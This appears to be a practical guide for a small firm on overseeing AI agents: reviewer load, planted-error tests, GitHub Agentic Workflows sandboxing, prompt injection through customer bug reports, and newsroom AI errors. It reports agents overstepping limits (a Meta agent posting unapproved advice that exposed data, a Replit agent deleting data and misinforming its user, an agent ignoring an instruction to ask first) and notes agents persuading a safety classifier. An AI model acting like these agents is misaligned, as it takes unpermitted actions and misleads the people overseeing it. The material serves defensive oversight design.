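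Automated checks should run before a person reviews anything. A script can confirm that the price in a post matches the price list, that the post's links work, or that a bug report proposed for closure as a duplicate points to a report that exists. Code has to pass its tests. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers ranked an expected self-review before submission, by hand or with an AI tool, as the most helpful of 14 changes to the review process. The survey recorded their opinions and did not measure whether self-review caught more errors.

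AI reviewers are less helpful than their popularity suggests. In the same survey, respondents who had used them reported slightly more difficulty keeping up, perhaps because overloaded people are more likely to use them. Nearly half worried, at least half the time, that their own review was too shallow after they had relied on AI. The firm can use an AI reviewer to find problems, but during the pilot the human review shouldn't be any shorter when the AI finds none. Otherwise the firm will be testing two systems at once and won't know which one failed.

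People should then make a small number of decisions about finished outputs. For the firm's code, that means 30 reviews a week instead of 300 prompts. The 39% rejection rate for plans is encouraging because a person can also read a plan from beginning to end.

Reducing the number of decisions does not always improve them. In Yan's experiment, one group set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but this group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve each action. Participants had mostly set the rules to "ask", and they then approved most of the overreach when asked. Decisions can also be too large. If an agent rewrites 60 files in one pull request, the firm can't realistically review them all well in a single approval, so it should set a maximum size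 for changes and send larger ones back to be split.

Each approval request should include the evidence the reviewer needs to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent take every action without prompts ("YOLO mode"). In 31, the prompt had shown a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. If the agent proposes closing a customer's bug report as a duplicate, the reviewer should see both reports, the result of the attempt to reproduce the fault, and the message the customer will receive.

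The agent's explanation is the risky part of this bundle. Anthropic says it hides the agent's messages from its classifier because the agent could talk the classifier into a bad decision. When the company included those messages along with the results of the agent's tools, the classifier did worse on its tests. People may be just as easy to persuade, and a fluent paragraph on why a report is a duplicate is easier to accept than to check. The firm should put the raw evidence first and the agent's argument last, and keep both short, because reviewers will be more tempted to approve a longer file without reading it.

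Limiting how many requests each reviewer handles protects their attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a set number of requests, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each additional one, down to 20%. With that number set at 25, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer received every action, compared with 42% when the reviewer received only 64% of actions. These figures depend on an invented fatigue curve and a weak automatic guard, so they support having a limit but not any particular number.

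The firm could start by limiting each reviewer to 20 closures in a sitting and ten hours of review a week, then adjust both numbers. Anything above the limit would have to wait, which delays customers, so reports from customers who can't send invoices should go first. A limit also wouldn't prevent the mistakes people make while fresh, which were most of the mistakes in Anthropic's experiment.

Every approval step needs a named owner. If any of five colleagues may approve a closure, each can assume another will check it properly. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. The owner should not be the person who gave the agent the task, since that person has a stake in the result.

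Ownership has two drawbacks. First, Yu and colleagues saw approvals rise and comments fall when the same person approved the same agent's work every week. They recommend rotating reviewers and taking a second look at long runs of approvals. The firm can do both and still have one person responsible for each decision if it changes the owner every two weeks. Second, an owner can be blamed for a queue that nobody could have reviewed properly, so owners need the authority to stop the agent when the queue exceeds their limit.

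Reviewers can also lose the skills they need to oversee the AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that extended use of AI erodes these skills, but it is a position paper, so the size of the effect in a twelve-week pilot is unknown. As a precaution, the owner could sort ten of the 150 weekly bug reports by hand, without seeing the agent's suggestions. This would take little time and would also give the firm a few independent answers to compare with the agent's.

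### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

Even with all of these measures in place, reviewers might still miss most errors. Approval records show what reviewers rejected, but not what they wrongly approved. To find out how many errors reviewers miss, the firm has to deliberately add some to the work they review.

*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test of the checks on research agents, using 65 planted defects, including invented values and confusions of degrees with radians, and 69 changes with no planted defect. The checks stopped 64 of the 65 defects. The clean changes were included because a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The AI models that caught the most defects also wrongly rejected the most clean changes, although many of their objections pointed to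 real weaknesses.

Studies of human reviewers can use the same method. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) planted eight defects in an AI's plan and data analysis and counted how many of 20 participants raised each one. A catch counted only if it could be tied to words the participant had written. Five defects were visible in the text, and the other three could be found only by checking a claim against its evidence. The firm should plant both kinds, and the second is more like the mistakes a fluent agent makes.

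For closures, the firm could add two deliberately wrong proposals a week. One might mark a report as a duplicate of a bug that only looks similar, and another might claim that the agent couldn't reproduce a bug when the log shows that it did. Someone who doesn't review closures prepares these proposals, keeps a list of them and makes sure they use test accounts, so that a missed one never reaches a customer. Reviewers give a short reason when they reject a proposal, and the firm counts a catch only when the reason names the planted error.

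After twelve weeks the firm has 24 results. If the reviewers caught 18, the measured catch rate is 75%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 88%. That is just enough to conclude that the gate on closures is above its 50% break-even point. If they caught 10, the estimate is 42% and the gate is probably losing money. The firm may get a warning sooner. If reviewers miss a quarter of the errors, nine planted ones give at least a 90% chance of seeing a miss, by the arithmetic Bodkin and colleagues use for their audits.

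Planting two errors a week adds six minutes of review and perhaps an hour of preparation. It also raises the share of wrong closures in the queue from 3% to nearly 8%, and reviewers who know that errors are coming will look harder, so the measured catch rate is likely to be too high. The method tests only the mistakes that the preparer thought of. Real errors found after approval should go on the same list, so that later planted errors resemble them.

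Staff may resent being tested in secret, so the firm should tell reviewers at the start that some proposals will be false, without saying which. It should also keep individual scores out of performance reviews. If a low score could harm their careers, reviewers would have good reason to reject anything doubtful, and the results would reflect their caution rather than their catch rate.

The firm should also plant its errors ahead of the automated checks, so that the test covers the scripts as well as the reviewer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) argues for measuring how reliably the whole arrangement catches problems, after allowing for gaps in automated monitoring and for failures by both monitors and people. At the companies it discusses, less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety reviewers, so testing only the people would leave out nearly everything. The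 firm should also record what stopped each planted error, because the overall catch rate doesn't show whether the reviewer is contributing. If the scripts catch 20 of 24 errors and the reviewer catches none of the remaining four, the overall rate is still 83%.

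## Setting up the sandbox and the agent's permissions

A reviewer sees only what an agent submits for review, and by then the agent may have run dozens of commands. The harm those commands can do depends on which files, networks and passwords the agent can access. The firm has to set these permissions before the first task, because an agent that can read the customer database and send messages can leak the data without anyone's approval.

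GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents on repository tasks, is a good system to study because GitHub publishes its design and default settings in detail. It left public preview on October 28, 2026, and is available on free and paid plans (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). Whatever tools the firm uses, it needs the same seven things, starting with an account for the agent.

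### Seven things to set up

A coding agent that works under a developer's account has all of that developer's permissions, and the records show its actions under the developer's name. The firm should instead give each agent its own identity, such as a GitHub App (an account for a program). After an incident, the firm can then see which changes the agent made and cut off its access without locking out a colleague. Somebody has to maintain the extra account, and a few features don't accept it. For example, a workflow that assigns tasks to Copilot needs a credential from a person's account because Copilot's interface rejects App credentials, according to GitHub's *Glossary*.

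Each task should start in a fresh sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits the files, networks and credentials an agent can reach. The firm deletes the sandbox when the task ends, so a malicious program left behind can't affect later tasks. InfoQ's *How GitHub Is Securing Agentic Workflows in Modern CI CD Systems* gives this as the reason GitHub's agents run in temporary environments. However, every task then has to reinstall the project's tools. Many coding agents are also built to run with full access to the computer and break inside a container, a common kind of sandbox. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a less restrictive mode that lets these agents use programs installed on the host machine and write to a few of its folders.

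An agent in a fresh sandbox also remembers nothing from earlier tasks, so teams may want to give it a shared memory. That brings back part of the danger, because an agent misled by a bug report could save a false note that a more trusted agent later relies on. Under GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), runs at each level of trust write to a separate store. A twelve-week pilot can probably do without shared memory.

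The sandbox then needs a list of permitted network addresses, which a firewall outside the sandbox enforces. The firm's coding agent might need only GitHub and the registry from which programmers download shared code. The list stops the agent from fetching a malicious tool from an unknown site or sending customer data there. In the first weeks, tasks will fail whenever somebody has forgotten to list an address the agent needs. GitHub's system also removes links to unlisted sites from anything the agent publishes, so a useful link to a customer's accounting software would disappear until somebody added the site. Even with a short list, an agent that can post on GitHub can put stolen data in a public comment, as GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) points out.

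The agent should therefore have read-only access by default. It can search the code and the bug reports but can't change either, which would have prevented the deletion at Replit. Its read access should also be limited, since the coding agent needs the code and some invented test invoices but not real customers' invoices or the credentials for live systems. Read-only access is very inconvenient because the agent can't finish any task on its own, so another program has to carry out its requests.

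Credentials should expire soon after the task that needs them, so that a stolen one is of little use. GitHub's system can create a token (a string of characters that works like a password) for a particular job and revoke it automatically, and the agent never holds it. The key for the language model also stays outside the sandbox, in a separate program that adds it to each request. A malicious program inside the sandbox can't steal the key, but it could still send requests through that program at the firm's expense. Short-lived tokens are also more trouble than a password saved in a file, because a long task can outlast its token and someone has to protect the permanent key that creates the tokens.

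Limits on the number of actions reduce the damage if an agent keeps repeating a mistake, such as commenting on every open report. The table shows the default limits listed in GitHub's *Safe Outputs*.

| Action | Default limit per run |
|---|---|
| Open a bug report | 1 |
| Comment | 1 |
| Close a bug report | 1 |
| Add labels | 5 requests, with up to 10 labels each |
| Remove labels | 3 requests |
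| Open a pull request | 1 |
| Merge a pull request (experimental) | 1 |

These limits apply to a single run of the agent. If every new bug report starts a run, a limit of one closure per run still allows 150 closures a week, although the firm expects only 40. The default spending caps of 10 dollars a run and 50 dollars a day for each workflow won't prevent this either. The sample triage workflow on GitHub's overview page costs about 43 cents a run, so the daily cap would allow about 116 runs, far more than the 30 or so reports the firm receives on a working day. Yet if a faulty release brought in 200 reports, the cap would leave more than 80 of them unsorted. The firm would do better to write a small script that pauses the agent after, say, 12 closures in a day.

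It should also set every limit explicitly, because defaults change and documentation lags behind. GitHub's glossary still gives the default for adding labels as 3.

Finally, the firm needs a log that the agent cannot edit, kept outside the sandbox. The agent's own report is no substitute, as Replit's agent showed when it misinformed its user about what he could recover. GitHub's system records network traffic at the firewall, requests to the language model at the program that holds the key, and tool calls at the tool gateway. The logs cost money to store, and the firm has to restrict who reads them because they may contain passwords or customer data. For this reason, GitHub leaves raw logs out of its automatic failure reports.

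### Why text from strangers rules out write permission

Prompt injection is text meant to instruct an agent that reads it. A person can plant it in a web page, a bug report or a comment, and the agent may follow it as if its own user had written it. Anyone with an account can send the firm a bug report, so its triage agent regularly reads text from strangers.

The firm should assume, as GitHub does in its design, that an agent will sometimes try to read and write things it shouldn't. An error rate measured on ordinary bug reports doesn't predict how the agent will handle a report written to mislead it, and an attacker can keep trying until one works. How bad the result is then depends on the permissions the agent has at that moment.

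GitHub describes an agent as dangerous when it has private data, untrusted content and outbound access at the same time. Outbound access includes writing, since a comment on a public report can expose private data. Write permission therefore lets a manipulated agent change or delete the firm's work and leak its data. Without write permission, the agent can still produce a bad request, but the request has to pass through a program that the untrusted content did not reach.

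A filter on what the agent reads is of limited help. On public repositories, GitHub's system by default hides from the agent anything written by someone who isn't an owner, member or collaborator. That suits a coding agent, but a triage agent couldn't see the customer reports it is supposed to sort, so GitHub suggests turning the filter off for such agents. Staff could instead label individual reports to let the agent read them, but somebody would then have to read all 150 reports a week first, and the firm would lose much of the benefit of using an agent.

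Agents that read only staff documents are safer than agents that also read strangers' text. The firm's blog agent reads only staff documents as long as it works from the product notes. If it also searches the web for background, its account should only be able to save drafts.

### Separating the request from the action

An executor is a separate program that holds write permission and carries out only the permitted actions an agent has requested. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, a customer's report of wrong dates on exported invoices would go through these steps:

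1. Before any report arrives, a developer writes the agent's instructions and declares the actions it may request, such as adding a label or posting a comment. A compiler turns this file into a fixed workflow. In its strict mode, it refuses to produce a workflow that gives the agent write permission.
2. The report arrives and starts a run. The system cleans the text first, for example by disabling hidden markup and removing links to sites that the firm has not listed.
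3. The agent reads the report and searches the code in its sandbox, with read-only access.
4. To add a label, the agent fills in a structured request with the type of action, the report's number and the label. The system saves the request to a file and returns a receipt. The receipt confirms only that the system has recorded the request.
5. When the agent has finished, a detection job examines the file and any proposed code. In this job a second AI agent, also without write permission, looks for leaked passwords, malicious code and signs of prompt injection. Depending on the settings, a finding either blocks the requests or sends them for review. If the check itself breaks down, nothing goes ahead.
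6. The executor compares each request with the declared actions and limits, cleans the text again and carries out what remains. For this report it needs write access to bug reports, but not to the code.

According to GitHub's *Example*, if the developer had declared only labels and comments, the system would block an agent's request to open a pull request before it reached GitHub.

The developer can limit the executor further. By default, it closes or comments on only the report that started the run, so a misleading report can't make the agent close someone else's report. The firm can also list the labels the executor accepts. This matters because many teams use particular labels to start other automated jobs, and an agent that can add any label could start those jobs.

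The executor opens pull requests as drafts, and the agent can't override that setting. By default, the executor also refuses changes to certain files, including lists of outside software packages, security settings and the instruction files that agents read, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*. Protecting the instruction files prevents one manipulated run from changing the instructions that all later runs follow.

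These protections make the agent less convenient to use. A fix that needs a new package fails unless the firm has set the system to open a report for a person instead. Pull requests from these workflows also don't start the project's automated tests by default, so a reviewer who assumes the tests have run may approve untested code. The firm can supply an extra credential that starts the tests, but it then has to keep that credential secure.

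The detection job is the least certain part of the sequence. It uses the same AI engine as the agent unless the developer picks another, so text that fools one might well fool the other. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes what the job looks for and how to reduce false alarms, but gives no catch rate. The firm can roughly estimate the rate by testing this job too when it plants errors for its reviewers.

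An executor can also leave work half done. If an agent requests a comment on a bug report and then the report's closure, and the closure fails, the comment stays, because the system doesn't undo completed steps. A customer might then read that the firm has closed a report that is still open. An agent can mark one request as dependent on another, so the firm should instruct it to request the closure first and make the comment depend on it.

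These protections don't cover parts of a workflow that bypass the executor. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that they don't cover write permissions that a team grants directly or jobs it writes itself. The firm would need to write its own job to send the blog agent's text to WordPress. It should give that job a Contributor account, which can't publish, and have somebody review the job's code as carefully as that of any other program that holds a password.

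### When the executor acts without a person

GitHub's documentation warns that, depending on the settings, the executor may publish content or merge pull requests automatically. InfoQ's earlier article is therefore wrong for some configurations when it describes all changes in GitHub's system as subject to approval before they take effect. The diagram in *Security Architecture* has an arrow marked "Approved" leading to the executor, but that approval comes from the detection job. A manager who sees the word should ask who or what gave the approval.

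The firm can turn the executor into an approval gate by attaching it to a protected environment, a GitHub setting that withholds credentials until named reviewers approve the job. Without those credentials, the executor cannot write anything, whatever the agent has requested.

This setting covers all the actions of a workflow together. If one workflow both labels and closes reports, the reviewer has to approve the labels too, although labels aren't worth reviewing. The firm should put labels and closures in separate workflows and require a reviewer only for closures. The setting also covers some jobs that run before and after the executor, so it is worth doing a trial run to see how many approvals each report needs.

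GitHub's specification describes manual approval as a bottleneck that defeats the purpose of automation, and the firm's calculations support this view for labels. But the specification also acknowledges that an agent may produce plausible but inappropriate content within its limits. It proposes monitoring, anomaly detection and periodic review as remedies, all of which can come too late. For example, a comment that promises a customer a refund contains no password, forbidden link or malicious code, and the customer receives it by email before anybody looks at the log. An executor can limit the number of such comments, but only somebody who knows the refund policy can tell that this one is a mistake.

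### Running the agent in preview

GitHub's system has a preview mode called staged mode. The agent does all its work on real reports, but the executor changes nothing and writes a summary of what it would have done. For a comment, the summary shows the text and the report it would appear on. For a pull request, it shows the title, description and changed code. GitHub's *Staged Mode* recommends running a new workflow on a real event, reading the preview, adjusting the instructions and repeating until the output looks right.

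The firm could run the agent in preview for the week before the pilot. A colleague would read the 40 or so proposed closures, which takes about two hours, and count the wrong ones. This would replace the guessed error rate with a first measurement, without emailing any customers. A week is long enough to expose a bad agent, since one that was wrong 20% of the time would make about eight mistakes. It is too short to confirm that an agent is good, because at the assumed 3% error rate there is about a 30% chance of finding no mistakes.

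A team can also turn on preview for one type of action and let the others take effect. The firm might let labels go live in the first week while closures stay in preview. If a colleague reads each proposed closure and closes the report by hand, the preview works as a simple approval gate. This takes some extra clicking but needs no protected environment.

When a team writes its own job, GitHub's system sends the job a signal that preview is on, but the team has to program the job to respond. If the firm's WordPress job isn't programmed to respond, it will create real drafts during a preview. That does little harm with a Contributor account, but a job that sent email would send it to real customers.

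### Testing the limits before the pilot

Previewing the agent's requests doesn't test whether its limits work, because the executor doesn't attempt the write. Before the pilot begins, someone has to attempt each forbidden action for real and confirm that it fails.

The tester should open a session inside the sandbox and type the commands directly, with the credentials the agent would have, rather than ask the agent to break the rules. If the agent refused, the firm still wouldn't know whether the sandbox works, and the same agent might agree on another day or after reading a misleading report. The tester can submit requests to the executor in the same way, because GitHub's system has a command for this. These are real requests, so the tester should use a spare repository with invented customers.

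| Attempt | What should stop it |
|---|---|
| Open a web address that isn't on the list | The firewall |
| Change a label or push code directly from the sandbox | Read-only access |
| Read an invented password stored with the executor's real ones | The separation between sandbox and executor |
| Open a file that the previous task left behind | The fresh sandbox |
| Connect to another agent's sandbox | The firewall |
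| Request two closures in one run | The limit on closures |
| Request closure of a report other than the one that started the run | The executor's settings |
| Request an action that nobody declared | The executor's settings |
| Request a change in another repository | The executor's settings |
| Delete an entry from the log | Storage outside the sandbox |

Sandboxes isolate agents only if their settings are correct, and one mistake could let a manipulated agent pass misleading text to another. Teams may overlook connections between sandboxes because sandboxes are meant to be isolated.

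The tester should pair each forbidden action with a similar one that is allowed. If the sandbox has no working network connection, every forbidden address will fail, and the firewall will appear to work even if nobody has switched it on. So the tester also opens a permitted address, and requests one closure, which should succeed, before requesting two. The log should show both attempts and which part of the set-up stopped the forbidden one. A missing entry counts as a failure even if the action was blocked, because the firm would need that entry after a real incident.

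GitHub's specification also recommends testing the agent with text written to mislead it, and checking that the agent's job has no write permission in the compiled workflow. The permission check takes a minute, since anyone on the team can open the file that lists the permissions. It is worth repeating whenever somebody edits the workflow, because a single line can grant write permission.

The firm should rerun the whole table after any upgrade, because GitHub labels the specification a working draft and warns that later versions may break compatibility. If an attempt that should fail succeeds, the agent stays in preview until someone fixes the cause and the tester tries again.

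## Posts: what a person must check before publication

With its limits tested, the worst the firm's blog agent can do on the website is save a bad draft. The firm's earlier estimates showed that a person should approve each of the 20 posts the firm publishes a week. They didn't show which smaller steps around a post also need approval, or what the approver should do in the 15 minutes the firm allows.

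### Eight steps and a verdict on each

| Step | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Research | No approval | The agent only reads, and its notes stay inside the team |
| Outline | No approval | A bad outline wastes a few minutes |
| Draft | No approval | Visitors can't see it |
| Alternative versions, such as a newsletter or a translation | Approve each one before use | Rewriting can add errors that the original didn't have |
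| Scheduling | Approve the text and the time together | A scheduled post goes out with nobody watching |
| Publishing | Approve | Readers and email subscribers see it at once |
| Replying to comments | Approve each reply | A reply can make a promise in the firm's name |
| Correcting a published post | Approve, ahead of other work | The edit is public immediately |

The agent can research, outline and draft without approval because nothing leaves the team. A colleague may still want to see the outline of a long post, since its argument is easier to change at that stage, but skipping this check only risks some extra rewriting. Errors in the agent's research notes carry over into the draft, so the approver has to check the draft against the original sources, not the notes.

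Each alternative version of a post needs its own check, even if somebody has approved the original, because the agent writes new sentences for it and any of them can be wrong. If the agent wrote two more versions of each of the 20 weekly posts, and each version took five minutes to check, the firm would need another 3 hours and 20 minutes of review a week. It has about half an hour to spare. During the pilot, each version should therefore count as one of the 20 posts. A translation also needs an approver who reads the language.

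Scheduling is harmless if the agent only suggests a time. But an agent that can still edit a post between approval and publication can publish text nobody has read, so any change after approval should send the post back to the approver. The approver should also check the scheduled time, since a post that announces a feature two days before its release will confuse customers.

Even short replies need a check before publication, because a single line can promise a refund, confirm a fault that the firm hasn't confirmed, or argue with a customer in public. Checking 15 replies at two minutes each would use up the firm's spare half hour. To reduce the checking, the agent could draft replies only to comments that ask a question, and staff could leave the rest unanswered.

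A correction is more urgent than a new post because a wrong price keeps costing money while the fix waits for approval. The agent can look for errors in old posts and draft corrections. Any member of staff should be able to take a faulty post offline without approval, which stops most of the loss while a person checks the correction.

### An internal post at Meta

Publishing includes posts that only colleagues can read. In March 2026 an agent at Meta, the company that owns Facebook, caused a serious security incident with a single answer on an internal forum. The technology news site The Information broke the story after seeing internal messages and an incident report. Its account and the coverage that followed give this sequence:

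1. A Meta employee posted a technical question on the forum.
2. A software engineer asked an in-house agent, similar to OpenClaw, to analyse the question.
3. The agent did the analysis and then posted its answer on the forum. The engineer had not told it to post anything and had not approved the answer.
4. The employee who had asked the question followed the advice, as Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* recounts. The advice was wrong.
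5. This set off a chain of events that opened systems holding company and user data to engineers who had no authorisation to see them.
6. The access lasted nearly two hours. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest level, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*.

Meta confirmed the incident and told The Information that nobody had mishandled user data. Its spokesperson also stressed that the agent had made no technical changes itself and that the employee knew the answer came from a bot, according to Futurism. In its report, Meta mentioned other contributing problems but did not specify them. Some of the fault probably lay in Meta's access controls, because one employee's mistake should not open so much data to so many people.

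The spokesperson's defence is the most useful part of the story for a firm planning a pilot. The agent could only write text, but it still caused harm because an employee with much wider permissions acted on what it wrote. A firm that judges an agent's risk by the agent's own permissions would have rated this one as harmless. The Decoder notes that the post was labelled as AI-generated, but the employee followed the advice anyway.

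Approval might not have caught the error, since the engineer would have had to recognise that the advice was wrong. But the engineer was considering the same question and could have tested the advice or withheld it. Without approval, the advice reached the forum before anyone at Meta had decided it was worth giving.

A rule would have covered the case: the agent gives its answer to the person who started the task, and only that person can pass it on. The firm has to enforce the rule by giving the agent an account that can read the forum but not post there, because an agent can fail to follow an instruction to ask first, as Yue's agent did with her email.

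Not every internal message needs approval. A daily count of new bug reports in the staff chat can go out without it, because the count is unlikely to lead anyone to break something. An answer that explains how to change a customer's account or repair a database needs approval, because a colleague may follow it step by step.

### What newsrooms missed

News organisations publish far more than an invoicing firm, and rivals report their mistakes. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), in the trade publication Press Gazette, contains a running list of such cases. The list includes only errors that somebody noticed, so it can't be used to measure how often review works, but it is good evidence of what reviewers overlook.

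In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published an article with quotations that Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps to maintain a popular programming library, had never said or written. The reporter told readers that he was ill and in a hurry when he tried to use an AI tool to copy exact passages from Shambaugh's blog. The tool refused because the blog post described harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with a paraphrase, mistook it for a quotation and did not check it against the blog. The site pulled the article the same day, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) called the case a serious failure of its standards, and the site later fired the reporter.

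Nobody searched the blog post for the quoted sentence, a check that takes less than a minute. An editor who only read the article would probably have approved the quotation, because it was smooth, sensible and close to what Shambaugh believed. Having a second named author did not prevent the error. A rule covering only AI-written articles would not have applied, because the reporter wrote the text himself.

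Ars Technica has since banned the use of AI tools to extract or summarise material that it then attributes to a named source. The invoicing firm could get much of the same protection with less effort by having its agent leave a gap wherever a customer's words belong and having a person paste them in from the transcript.

McClatchy, an American newspaper publisher, did have an approval step. Its Content Scaling Agent rewrites finished stories for different audiences, and McClatchy tells its journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". In April 2026 the *Sacramento Bee* used it for an article about sexual assault allegations against a politician. One sentence mixed up the experiences of different accusers, according to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026). The reporters who wrote the original story had reviewed the new version and missed the mistake. The paper removed the line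 without running a correction. McClatchy disputes part of this. It told CJR that its journalists had confirmed the article was factual and that an editor had found one attribution unclear.

Either way, the missing check was to match each statement to the witness who made it. CJR suggests that the tool gave reporters extra work, since they now have to look for errors they would never have made themselves. They may also have missed this error because every detail in the faulty sentence presumably came from their own notes, so nothing in it would have looked strange to them. A colleague who didn't know the story would have had to look up each detail. The *Bee*'s evening roundups, made with the same tool, have also given the wrong day of the week, which a short script could catch.

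In September 2026, Cleveland.com ran a story under the name of a reporter who was on her honeymoon and had neither written nor read it. The site later credited the story to its Express Desk, which uses AI tools to help produce articles that staff review and edit. In a note, the site admitted an error but didn't explain whether a person or a program had added her name. If staff did review the story, nobody asked her whether it was hers. An approver would have caught the error only by checking the byline. It would be safer for the publishing software to block a person's name until that person has approved the post.

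Tobitt's list also has plainer failures:

| Publisher | What readers saw | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, April 2026 | An AI summary of a Canadian politician's views, printed as a quotation | A comparison with the speech |
| *Bristol Live*, July 2026 | A chatbot's offer to write more headlines, at the end of a Facebook post | Reading to the last line |
| *Politiken*, May 2025 | A fact box with wrong prizes and books | The fact-check that its own rules required |
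| *Chicago Sun-Times*, May 2025 | A summer reading list with books that don't exist | Any review by its own editors |

Almost any approver would have stopped the Facebook post and, after a few searches, the reading list. The *Sun-Times* got the list from an outside supplier and printed it without its editors reviewing it. The approval step therefore belongs immediately before publication, where it covers every text regardless of who supplied it. *Politiken*, a Danish newspaper, required a person to check AI-written boxes, but this box was published unchecked, so the requirement evidently depended on staff remembering it.

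Editors who approve a post without tracing its facts can miss many errors. From November 2022, the technology site CNET published 77 short explainers on personal finance that it had drafted with an AI tool. Its editors wrote the outlines and edited the drafts before publication. After readers learned of errors in one article, CNET audited all 77 and corrected 41. Only a small number needed substantial changes, and the others had minor errors such as transposed numbers. The models of 2022 were far weaker than today's, so the share of articles corrected is a poor guide to how often the firm's agent will be wrong, but editors can still miss errors in text they have worked through.

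### Checking a draft in 15 minutes

The approver needs the draft and the material behind it, which for the firm usually means the product notes, the price list and any interview transcript. The agent can attach a list that links each claim to its source. This saves searching, but the approver should open the source itself, because an agent that misquotes a customer in the draft can misquote her in the list as well. The check then has three parts:

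1. Trace every quotation, number, name and link to its source. A quotation has to match word for word. Anything without a source comes out.
2. Check every claim about a living person. It has to be true, the post has to attach it to the right person, and the firm needs a good reason to publish it.
3. Read the whole post for tone, from the title to the last line.

The approver checks tone last because the earlier corrections change the wording, and anyone who started with tone would have to check it again. Also, if time runs out, an awkward sentence does much less harm than a wrong price.

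Here is an invented draft in which a colleague has planted two errors:

> **Export a whole year of invoices in one file**
>
> From Monday 18 January, you can export up to 5,000 invoices at once, up from 500. The new export comes with every plan. Maria Okafor, who runs a bakery in Leeds, tried it in December. "It saved me a whole afternoon at the end of the quarter," she says. Last year she filed her tax return late because collecting her invoices took so long. Our help page explains each step.

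Nothing in it looks wrong. The approver goes through it with the sources open:

| Passage | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 18 January | Release calendar | Correct, and the 18th is a Monday |
| 5,000 and 500 invoices | Product notes | Correct |
| "comes with every plan" | Price list | **Planted error:** the cheapest plan doesn't include it |
| Maria Okafor, bakery, Leeds, December | Customer record and transcript | Correct |
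| "It saved me a whole afternoon" | Transcript | **Planted error:** she said "It probably saved me an hour or so" |
| The late tax return | Transcript | True, but she never agreed to its publication |
| Help page | The page itself | Opens and describes the new export |

The error about the plans would bring in customers who expect a feature they haven't paid for, and the firm might have to give it to them. The altered quotation is the same kind of mistake as the one at Ars Technica. It keeps the speaker's general meaning but attributes a stronger claim to her, and she is the person most likely to notice.

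The agent found the detail about the tax return in the transcript, where Okafor had mentioned it in passing, and used it because it fitted the story. The detail has a source, so it passes the first part of the check, but it fails the second because it tells the public, and perhaps the tax office, something that could embarrass a customer. The approver deletes it or asks Okafor about it.

Seven look-ups at about a minute and a half each take ten or eleven minutes, which leaves four or five of the 15 minutes for reading the post through. An approver can't check a post with 30 figures in that time, and should take longer or send it back for a shorter version rather than check only a third of the figures. Reviewers also get more careless over a long session, so the firm should spread its 20 posts over the week.

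Scripts can do some of these checks. One can search the transcript for the exact text of each quotation, and another can search the post for leftover chatbot phrases, which appeared in the *Telegraph*, *Marie Claire Australia* and *Bristol Live* in 2026.

A script is also the best way to find copied text, which the three parts of the check would miss because it has no quotation marks around it. In January 2026 the *New York Times* ran a book review in which an AI tool had included material from a *Guardian* review, and neither the freelance reviewer nor the paper noticed until a reader wrote in. The firm keeps a log of the pages its agent opened, so a script can compare the draft with those pages and highlight any long run of shared words. The script would still miss facts that the agent copied and reworded.

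Claims about living people need particular care in posts that criticise someone. The article that Ars Technica withdrew was about such a post. An account that appeared to belong to an AI agent had offered a code change to Shambaugh's project. After he declined it, a website linked to the account accused him by name of "gatekeeping". 404 Media could not establish whether an agent had written and published the attack by itself. If the firm's agent writes an unkind reply to a customer who left a bad review, the customer will blame the firm whether or not the agent acted alone.

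### What Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has given some firms another reason to check posts properly and keep a record of the checks. Under Article 50(4), a firm that publishes AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose the use of AI. The firm is exempt if the text has "undergone a process of human review or editorial control", as the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the Act, and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

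The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in the summer of 2026, but in Article 50 it replaced only paragraph 7, on codes of practice. Paragraph 4 kept its wording and its date. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a grace period until December 2, 2026 covered only AI suppliers' duty to put machine-readable marks on their systems' output. Firms that publish AI-written text had no grace period, although they need not label anything they generated before August 2. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, and authorities can take a small firm's size into account.

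The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these conditions. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Under the guidelines, "public interest" is broad and covers politics, public health, consumer safety, and economic or financial developments that people may debate. It excludes advertisements and product descriptions unless they make claims about subjects such as health, safety or sustainability. The draft about exporting invoices is therefore probably exempt, but a post explaining a new law on electronic invoicing probably isn't.

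Under the EU AI Act, text on a company's internal network doesn't count as published. Article 50(4) would not have covered the Meta post, even though the post led to a Sev 1 incident. A firm therefore shouldn't use the Act's definition of publication to decide which posts need approval. The Act also covers firms outside the EU that direct their AI-written text to readers there.

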